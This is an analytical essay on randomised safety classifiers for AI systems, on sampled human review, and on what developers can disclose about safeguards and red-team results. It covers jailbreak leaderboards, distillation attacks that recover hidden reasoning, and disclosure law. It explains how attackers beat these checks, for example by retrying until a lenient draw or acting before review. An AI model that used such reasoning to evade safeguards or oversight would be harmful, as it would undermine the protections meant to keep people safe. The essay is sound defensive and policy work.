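Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, studied a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker slightly alters its inputs. They assumed that altering inputs carries some penalty for the attacker, such as the risk of being noticed after too many queries. If neither side randomises, the game has no Nash equilibrium, because the attacker's best reply to any classifier gives the defender a reason to switch. They proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better in this game. On CIFAR-10, their mixture labelled 55% of pictures correctly under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for ordinary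 adversarial training.

Mixtures help because an input that fools one classifier may not fool another. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, restated here for requests to an AI system. Half of the requests are harmful and lie at 0 on a line, while the other half are harmless and divided equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any request by up to one unit. Classifier L allows only requests to the left of −½, and classifier R allows only those to the right of +½.

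If the developer always uses L, the attacker moves every harmful request to −1, where L allows it. The attacker in this model also wants harmless requests refused, so he moves those at −1 to 0, where L blocks them. L already blocks the harmless requests at +1, so it gets every request wrong. Always using R fails in the same way. If the developer picks L or R with equal odds, the attacker has to move each harmful request left or right without knowing which classifier will check it, so half of them are blocked.

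| Rule | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L only, or R only | All | All | 100% |
| L or R at random | Half | All | 75% |
| Allow a request only if both L and R would | None | All | 50% |

The first two rows come from Meunier and colleagues' example. The third is a fixed rule that uses the same two classifiers and does better than the random choice by blocking everything. Nobody would want that in a product, but it illustrates a general result. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any random classifier with two possible verdicts, some deterministic rule makes no more errors under attack. The rule compares the probability that the random classifier chooses a given verdict with a fixed cut-off. In the example, the developer allows a request only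 if the random classifier would be certain to allow it.

This theorem doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, because it drops their assumption that the attacker is penalised for altering inputs. However, the fixed rule has to run every classifier on each request, while the random choice runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) mention limited computing needs as one attraction of random selection in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem also fails when there are more than two verdicts. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed cases with several categories in which randomising significantly reduces the best achievable error, in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. Randomisation might therefore matter more for a system that sorts requests into several kinds than for one that only allows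 or blocks them.

#### How different the classifiers need to be

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues also showed that a mixture's error rate under attack is the average of its members' error rates minus the "matching penny gap", which measures how often an attacker could fool certain classifiers separately but not all of them with the same input. A mixture therefore beats its best member exactly when this gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error rate and the best member's error rate.

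Suppose an attacker can get the same 30% of his harmful requests past either classifier A or classifier B. For 20% of all requests, one wording fools both classifiers, but for the other 10% he has to choose which one to fool. If the developer picks A or B with equal odds, the attacker succeeds with the 20% and half of the 10%, or 25% in all, which is five points lower than against either classifier alone. If B were weaker and let 44% through, the average for the two classifiers would be 37%, and the mixture would have to let through over seven points less than that average to be better than using A alone.

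All of this assumes that the attacker gets only one try. An attacker who can repeat his request needs two tries on average to reach the classifier his wording fools, so he eventually succeeds with the full 30%. If A and B were weak on different requests, he would do better against the mixture than against either alone, because he would need only one of them to fail. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with many attempts are a separate problem, and say they study a classifier's average accuracy instead.

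Even when an attacker gets only one try, a good mixture has proved hard to build. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues report that later work showed the training methods of both Pinot's and Meunier's teams to be inadequate, so Pinot's figure of 55% is best treated as outdated. Dbouk and Shanbhag likewise say that random mixtures turned out more vulnerable than their designers claimed. But they add that a random mixture never does worse under attack than its worst member, whereas averaging the same classifiers' scores into one fixed verdict can do worse.

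#### Randomising the threshold

Randomising the threshold seems to be the cheapest option, since the developer needs only one classifier. But a request that scores low enough to pass the strictest threshold also passes all the others, so the matching penny gap is zero. If the attacker wants to get one particular request through, the developer does at least as well with the best single threshold.

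A random threshold can still help if the attacker chooses how much detail to ask for. Suppose a more detailed harmful answer gets a higher classifier score, and its value to him equals that score. With a fixed threshold of 0.6, he asks for an answer scoring 0.6 and gets it. If the threshold is 0.4 or 0.8 with equal odds, he can ask for 0.4 and always get it, or ask for 0.8 and get it half the time, so he gains 0.4 on average either way. If honest requests are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1, both the fixed and random thresholds refuse 40% of them. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a related result in a more general model, where the defender's best policy amounts to choosing at random among threshold classifiers.

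This again depends on the attacker having only one try. If the threshold is redrawn on each try, he can keep asking for 0.8 until the looser threshold comes up, which takes two tries on average, and end up with more than the fixed threshold would have given him.

### Randomly altered inputs

For years, researchers working on image classifiers tried another kind of randomness. They altered each picture at random before classifying it, for instance by resizing or rotating it, hoping that attackers could not tailor their changes to a picture they couldn't predict. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues showed that this gave little protection.

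Earlier researchers had broken randomised defences with a technique that averages over many random alterations. Gao and colleagues found that the technique was rarely necessary. They attacked five published defences with standard methods meant for classifiers without randomness, running them for more small steps, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. A defence that rotated each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction failed on every image they tested.

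More randomness can also make a classifier less accurate, and training it to cope weakens the defence. For example, a classifier trained only on upright pictures makes mistakes on rotated ones, so its developer trains it on rotated pictures too. The better it copes with rotation, the less rotation disrupts an attack. Gao and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier with two categories, and protection also fell in their experiments as the classifier learned to ignore the random changes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also warns that altering inputs may reduce accuracy on harmless ones.

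Lucas and colleagues tested whether the protection these defences did give came from their randomness. They fixed the random numbers in three defences, then attacked the fixed and random versions with full knowledge of how they worked. For randomised smoothing, the two versions performed the same once about five noisy copies voted, so an attacker who knew the noise did no better than one who didn't. A second defence gave nearly identical results in both versions. The third, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model, was right 88% of the time with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between just two noise patterns raised the 67% to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise.

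Those attackers had the classifier's parameters, whereas customers of a hosted AI system only see what gets through. Randomness may be more useful in the hosted setting, because it makes each answer a less reliable guide to what the classifier will do next. In a talk on the 2022 paper, Gao concedes that such defences still make it harder to attack a system from outside. Randomness slows down people who are trying to learn how a classifier behaves, but this has to be weighed against the help it gives to people who resubmit the same request, since each attempt gets a new random draw.

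### Tests on language models

Language-model defences have had few tests of this kind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. This is a reason for caution about early claims that a defence works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

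The defence in *AlcaTRAz* has a hidden rule, but the experiments used fixed attacks that other people had designed against the unprotected model. The results therefore show how well the defence works against attackers who don't know it exists. The paper considers it realistic that attackers would know about the defence but not the rule, yet it doesn't test this case. It is also unknown whether the rule would stay hidden from someone who could send thousands of prompts.

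A useful test would compare fresh draws, draws fixed for each account and no randomisation, using the same classifiers and refusing the same number of honest requests in each case. Attackers would know the odds and could retry. The test should use OpenAI's measure for Astra, which counts the model as failing if any of *n* attempts succeeds, because an average over single attempts would hide the effect of retries.

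### Choosing conversations for human review

When a developer selects attempts at random for human review, each retry makes an attacker more likely to be reviewed at least once. Retrying helps him against a randomised classifier, though, because he needs to get past it only once.

If staff read a random 2% of conversations, an attacker who needs 20 conversations to succeed has a 33% chance of having at least one read. With 60 conversations, the chance is 70%. The developer can publish the rate, because knowing it doesn't help the attacker predict which conversations staff will read. Like Swire's hidden camera, the review is also invisible to the attacker at the time.

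If a developer handles a million conversations a day and each takes three minutes to read, reading 2% of them would take 1,000 hours of work daily. The developer can instead have staff read only conversations in which a classifier blocked something. If that happens in 0.4% of conversations and staff read a fifth of those, the work falls to 40 hours a day. An attacker whose requests get through 5% of the time then has about a 21% chance of succeeding before a reviewer reads one of his blocked requests, assuming that the reviewer always recognises the attack and bans him immediately.

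That last assumption is optimistic. An automated attacker can make 60 attempts in minutes, while a reviewer may not reach the first until the next day, after the attacker has the answer he wanted. Review is therefore better at catching people who need many sessions, such as for a long technical project, than at stopping a single dangerous answer. The developer can also learn what its classifiers miss from the reviewed sample, provided it includes conversations that no classifier flagged. Customers may dislike strangers reading their conversations, but they can at least see from the published rate how likely that is.

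However, outsiders cannot easily check the rate, so the developer is in the position of Conitzer's guard with the hidden posts. It would save money by reviewing less than it promised. An auditor with access to the review records could confirm the rate without revealing any draw.

### What inconsistency costs

Randomised classifiers treat identical requests differently, so one pharmacist might get an answer about a drug interaction while another who asks the same question is refused. If the classifier blocks the question half the time, an honest user who tries three times has an 88% chance of an answer, and will soon learn to retry after any refusal. Honest users would then look like attackers, making it harder to ban accounts for repeated requests. Assigning each account one classifier at random avoids this, but some customers would be stuck with the stricter classifier until the assignment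 changes.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that a classifier used for important decisions should always give the same input the same label. It proposes making a random classifier consistent by fixing a number of draws in advance and labelling every input by majority vote across them. With enough draws, the fixed version's error under attack is, with high probability, close to the original's. The developer gains consistency but loses the hidden draw and uses more computing power.

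Randomisation would also give auditors more work. If a jailbreak succeeds on one draw in 100, a tester must try it about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Tramèr and colleagues call defences with random elements "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Lucas and colleagues tested a deterministic defence with a known flaw by exhaustively checking small regions around each picture. This search found 95% of the vulnerable pictures found by any of their methods, while a single run of a standard attack found 63%. An exhaustive search is much less informative if the same input can give a different result the next time. A developer that does randomise should at least record each draw, so that it can reproduce a mistake when a customer or regulator asks about it.

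A mixture also sends some requests to a weaker check. Suppose a strong classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and a weak one misses 10%. If each request is equally likely to go to either, the average miss rate is 6%. Out of 20 different harmful requests, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 33% with the strong classifier alone to 71% with the mixture. After a serious incident, the developer would have to explain why it had randomly sent that request to the weaker classifier when a stronger one was available.

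### Which safeguards resemble patrols

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes applying security games, the models used for the airport patrols, to AI safety. Their results carry over to an AI safeguard only if the attacker cannot learn the outcome of the random draw before he acts, and if failed attempts have consequences serious enough to stop him from retrying until he gets a favourable draw.

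Human review comes closest to a case where randomisation works, if being caught means losing something valuable. A company that has passed identity checks for access to sensitive biology tools has a lot to lose, so a published review rate may deter its staff, as ticket inspections deter tram riders. The same rate will deter an anonymous user with a free account much less, because that user has almost nothing to lose.

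The randomly drawn string in a hidden marker reliably stays secret, and retrying doesn't help an attacker guess it. The developer doesn't need the theory of randomised patrols to choose the string, because they have no reason to prefer one string to another.

Choosing among classifiers at random works only if each account keeps the classifier it is assigned, new accounts are hard to get, and the attacker cannot tell which classifier he faces. The classifiers must also be about equally strong and fail on different attacks. A service for verified customers could arrange most of this, but the developer would still have to compare the mixture with running all the classifiers together. A random threshold is the least suitable form of randomisation, because it helps only by making a greedy attacker risk a refusal, and on most chat services a refusal does him little harm.

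Random choices in the classifier give no protection if the developer releases the model and its safeguards for download. Attackers can then run the classifier on their own computers and repeat the random draw as often as they like, or replace it with the result that suits them.

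## Which details of safety classifiers and red-team results can be published

A developer that runs the same fixed classifier on every request has no random choice to keep secret, so it must decide how much to disclose about the classifier itself. Publishing a detail helps attackers little if they could soon have learned it by sending requests, and more otherwise.

### What developers publish about their classifiers

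| What the developer publishes | What attackers gain | What outsiders gain | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a classifier exists | A hint about which services to avoid | A claim they can hold the developer to | OpenAI and Anthropic, among others |
| How it works in outline | An idea of how many checks an attack has to pass | A design that other developers can compare and copy | OpenAI and Anthropic, in system cards and posts |
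| Its rules | A list of covered subjects, without having to probe for it | A way to judge whether the rules forbid too much or too little | Anthropic, for its 2025 classifiers |
| Its parameters | A private copy to attack without the developer noticing | A copy to test, adapt and use | Meta, Google and OpenAI, for classifiers they offer to other companies |

Publishing an outline of a safeguard helps attackers only a little. Someone who reads that a low-compute check passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one knows to expect two checks, but still has to find wording that gets past both. Rival developers gain more, because they can build the same system.

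Google has sometimes disclosed less than this. In 2025 Google DeepMind used classifiers to guard against biological misuse, but in its report on a model with possibly dangerous biological skills, it didn't mention that the classifiers blocked harmful answers, or how reliably. Readers couldn't tell from the report whether the model was well protected.

Publishing a classifier's rules tells honest users what they may ask and saves attackers some time, since attackers can work out most of the rules by querying the classifier. Publishing its threshold is less useful to outsiders. A threshold of 0.8 means nothing to someone who doesn't have the classifier, but it gives a precise target to an attacker who has stolen or imitated it. Outsiders learn more from the share of honest requests the classifier refuses, which shows how the threshold affects users without revealing the number.

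Several companies publish the parameters of some classifiers. Meta released the first version of Llama Guard in 2023, Google released ShieldGemma in 2024, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Developers can use them to filter the inputs and outputs of their own AI products. This gives small firms filters they could not have built themselves, and lets researchers measure how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless requests in a language such as Swahili. It also lets attackers test attacks privately, as many times as they like. If a company trained its closed classifiers on similar examples, an attack developed on the open one may also work on them, much as pictures that fool one image classifier often fool another.

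OpenAI's open classifier judges each request against a policy that its user writes in plain language, separate from the model's parameters. A company can therefore keep its policy private and change it without retraining the model, which makes the policy a little more like a cryptographic key. But policies on subjects such as nerve agents probably all forbid much the same things, so an attacker can write a likely version and practise against the classifier with it.

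### OpenAI's defences against copying

OpenAI published a partial description of a different set of safeguards in November 2026. They protect against adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. The copy can gain the original's skills without its safeguards. Copiers particularly want the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes while working towards an answer, which OpenAI hides from users.

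OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* names the company's types of defence: training the model to resist extraction, running classifiers, restricting what customers can do through the API (the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model), and investigating groups of accounts that seem to act together. OpenAI also tested the defences with automated attackers that adapted as they went. On average, the attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported.

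OpenAI described some of the API restrictions in more detail. According to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the new models tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discard it if someone alters the earlier messages. Older models with weaker protection cannot read it. Attackers would have discovered both restrictions the first time an old method failed. Honest developers need to know about them, because otherwise they might not understand why a program that edits its conversation history loses reasoning.

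Attackers also learn from the figures which kind of extraction to try first, since extraction from the current request now works more than four times as often as extraction from an earlier one. This helps them little when the better route fails 99 times in 100.

#### What a reader can check

A customer can confirm that the API discards reasoning in the way OpenAI describes, but to reproduce the success rates, an outsider would have to attempt the extraction that OpenAI bans accounts for. OpenAI also says it is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra (OKDIARIO, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, 2026), so the old figure of 54.0% will become harder to reproduce.

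The two percentages also come from different models with different safeguards, so a rival deciding which defence to build first cannot tell from them whether the training, the classifiers or the API restrictions contributed most. OpenAI would have to switch the defences off one at a time to measure the effect of each.

The rates are also averages over six attacking models, whereas a real attacker would use the best of the six. If five models never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%.

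Even so, a low average is more reassuring here than it would be for weapons advice, because someone copying a model needs a lot of material rather than one dangerous answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* had already disclosed such a campaign on 30 September. It involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. If such requests succeeded at the rates in OpenAI's test, 16,000 of them would yield about 8,640 pieces of hidden reasoning at 54.0% and 32 at 0.2%.

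Tom's Hardware noted that the September post omitted the campaign's success rate, the models it had targeted and the number of users linked to Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer. Publishing the success rate would have given the operators little new information, since they knew what they had obtained. But it would have shown the public how serious the leak was, which OpenAI may not have wanted to publicise.

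OpenAI published a result that only partly supports its case for hiding the reasoning, which suggests that it doesn't publish only flattering results. It trained copies of a small model on a larger model's work, giving some the exact reasoning and others only what users normally see. The copies with the exact reasoning usually did better at cybersecurity tasks at first. After further training, they stayed ahead only when they could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and otherwise fell behind.

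A month earlier, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This range is wide, because copiers would get ten times as much data after a 90% cut as after a 99% cut. Readers can't compare the figure with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic estimated how much data real copiers were getting, while OpenAI measured how often its own test attacks worked.

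### Scores, types of attack and working attacks

Red-team results range from a single percentage to a text that anyone could paste into a chat window.

An attacker can use a summary score to see which model looks weakest, but not to learn how to break it. The score's usefulness to everyone else depends on how the testers attacked. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, tested 15 flagship models from five companies, using both single prompts and attacks that continued over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed against about 18% of single prompts and 73% of the longer attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from a few per cent to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate against the longer attacks, about 8%. A buyer who read only the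 single-prompt scores would have ranked these models wrongly, while an attacker could discover their weakness to longer attacks by continuing the conversation.

Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its failure rate under the longer attacks, but the Cisco team found no mention of this kind of difference in any model card or public benchmark it looked at. Publishing it would have helped customers choose the safer setting. Attackers might have learned to prefer the less safe one, but that was the default, so they would have used it anyway.

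Researchers have suggested other figures that developers could publish without describing an attack. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often they refuse harmless requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report what a model can do both before and after they add safeguards. A low score afterwards may mean that the safeguards work or that the model could not answer the questions even without them, and readers need both figures to tell which.

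Most public figures come from developers, but independent testers have begun to publish comparable ones. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers dozens of models. It puts the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker also found that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

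Gray Swan publishes its scores but keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Scale Labs similarly publishes only some of the prompts in its safeguard test. This secrecy is aimed more at developers than at attackers, because a model trained on the questions could score well without being any safer.

#### Naming the type of attack

Cisco suggested that developers go further and publish the success rate of each family of attacks with every new model. Customers could then see whether a model is weak against the methods they worry about, and other developers could check their own models for the same weakness.

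This also helps attackers concentrate on the techniques that work, which can greatly raise their success rate. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, compared 1,000 attacks that a computer assembled at random from a stock of techniques with 500 that an experienced tester built from the same stock, choosing techniques that tend to work. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks became universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Knowing which techniques work therefore multiplied the success rate by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. Against two better-protected models, none of the expert's 500 attacks became a universal jailbreak, so a list of successful attack types endangers a model mainly while its faults remain.

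#### Printing the attack

A working attack is the most dangerous thing to publish because using it takes no skill, but it also goes out of date fastest. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's report on these tests, that they rarely used published prompts word for word, because developers block widely shared ones. Instead, they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. People who can only copy a published prompt therefore benefit until it stops working, but those who can write their own can keep using the idea behind it.

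A tool that produces attacks is more dangerous than any single attack. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI can publish those percentages safely. If it published the model, developers could use it to test their own systems, but attackers could use it against every developer that had not yet done so.

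### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI used its stock of 67 attack techniques to rank the safeguards of flagship models from four companies. The team had adapted most of the techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and had developed a few itself. The testers tried each attack on dangerous requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and hacking. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain.

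| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The last figure, $14,200, is a statistical lower limit, not the amount the testers spent on each model. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 0.4%, or about one attack in 260. The lower limit is the number of attacks an attacker would need at that rate, multiplied by the cost of each. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many attacks on the same models and they had all failed, the limit would have been about ten times as high.

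The costs for Grok and Gemini also depend on FAR.AI's software, which an ordinary attacker would have to build. However, the automated judge missed almost a quarter of the successful attacks in a hand-checked sample and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the real number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the number in the table.

The results show that publicly known techniques, combined automatically, broke two leading models in mid-2026 for the price of a few restaurant meals. Two other models withstood all of these techniques, so a safeguard can hold even when the methods of attack are public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that every weakness found belongs to a known class that other companies already defend against with publicly described methods. In that sense, published attacks had helped the developers who acted on them and left the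 others exposed.

The test does not show how much publication helped attackers, because FAR.AI did not compare its techniques with secret ones, and nobody knows what an attack on Grok would have cost if the forums had never existed. Timm and colleagues checked whether the answers they obtained were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. They also left out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies, which they expect to be more effective against the strongest safeguards but much more expensive. Determined experts have got further. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave soon after his team tested GPT-5, Xander Davies reported that the team had broken every frontier model it tried, although this had become much harder.

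Safeguards can also get better in one domain and worse in others, which a single overall score would not show. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

A public ranking of models' safeguards gives customers and regulators a comparison that they could not easily make themselves, and gives the lagging companies a reason to improve. It might also send attackers to the weakest model, and FAR.AI itself warns that people refused by one model can try others. But the ranking saves attackers very little, because someone who can break Grok 4.5 for $58 can also find out cheaply that it is weak.

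FAR.AI used similar criteria to decide what to disclose. The public version gives counts and costs for each model, but identifies some of the most effective techniques only by number. The companies received the full version before publication so they could correct errors and fix faults. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and purpose.

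### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Security researchers favour staged disclosure, in which the companies see the findings first. This needs a time limit, because a company under no pressure may do nothing, as Anderson's team found.

Researchers followed this procedure after finding, in early July 2026, that they could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported the weaknesses to all three companies, and the attacks then stopped working. Their paper is dated 10 August, about five weeks after the tests, so by the time readers could study the flaw, they could no longer use it in the form the researchers had found.

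OpenAI traces the copying campaign to the first days of July. It peaked on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July. The researchers' report concerned related weaknesses, so some of the attackers evidently had similar ideas at the same time. Withholding the paper could not protect anyone from attackers who were already active, but it did prevent others from joining in before the repairs.

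AI flaws differ from most software flaws in two ways that affect how long to delay publication. Customers of a hosted model don't have to install a fix, so a few weeks may be enough where ordinary software needs months. But one flaw may affect many developers. If, before publishing, the finder tells only the company whose model they tested, the other developers learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

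Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a shared reporting system in 2025. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report, developers would promise not to punish those who test in good faith and follow the rules, and a coordinating centre would pass each report to every company it might concern. Parts of such a system already exist. OpenAI shared what it learned from the copying campaign through government channels and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and it gives other developers signs for recognising the accounts involved.

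A coordinating centre would also hold a large collection of working attacks on flaws that nobody had fixed yet, and a thief could steal them all in one break-in. The centre could hold less by storing only a description of each flaw and leaving the text of the attack with the finder. It would have to decide which companies to tell. A developer that releases models for download can use a report only to improve its next version, and may learn from it about attacks on its rivals' models.

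### Showing the details only to vetted parties

Outside experts can also test safeguards under confidentiality, and the developer can then publish part of what they found. OpenAI gave one of its AI agents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI found software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but when it combined them with an attack on the agent itself, it got through about half the time. OpenAI later described the attack in general terms, so the public learned that it had worked and how often, but not enough to repeat it.

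This can reassure the public only if people trust the testers and know roughly what they did. But in 2026 the White House discussed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of the most powerful models with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it did not plan to publish the details. According to a column in Semafor, companies would submit their models 30 days before release. The column notes the criticism from AI safety advocates, and adds that nobody approves new medicines by secret methods or uses secret tests for car safety.

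The column partly defends the government. Its author thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody can reliably certify a model as safe. He compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, when regulators still had decades of learning ahead. He sees the framework mainly as a way to give officials early warning of what new models can do. A government would want to keep that information private because it could help with both attack and defence.

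These points justify hiding the test tasks and the results that describe how to hack particular systems, but they are weaker reasons for hiding the procedure. An attacker gains almost nothing from reading which companies must submit models, who tests them and what happens if a model fails. If the procedure were public, critics could ask whether 30 days is enough, or whether it is sensible to exempt cheaper models, as the framework reportedly does. The car-safety comparison supports the same division, since regulators publish the standard a car has to meet. Gray Swan has also shown that an AI tester can explain its method while keeping its questions private.

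### What the law requires developers to publish

Developers in Europe and parts of the United States no longer decide all this themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter write a detailed report on each of their most capable models for the AI Office, which oversees the rules. They also publish a summary of the test results and safeguards where the public needs it to assess or reduce serious risks, but they can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

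Signatories to the code also agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. Under that procedure, the company cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. It can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would make a serious risk substantially worse.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, is binding. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the risk and how they use outside assessors. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Californian law therefore now requires companies to disclose, in some form, much of what the critic of Anthropic's safety reports wanted to keep confidential, including the thresholds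 at which a company would become concerned.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without giving it away, and keep the full version for five years. This gives readers some help in telling whether a company removed material to protect the public or its profits. The EU code lets companies remove material for much the same reasons without explaining each removal to the public, but the AI Office receives the fuller report.

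New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Neither state publishes these reports as they arrive. California will issue an anonymised summary each year, so an attacker cannot learn which company has just had a failure.

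None of these rules requires a developer to publish its classifier's thresholds or parameters, or the text of an attack that worked. A company could meet them with an outline of its safeguards and a summary of its tests, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic already publish. Readers still have to trust the company about anything it redacts. In California, though, a developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the state can compare the published version with the unredacted one the company had to keep.
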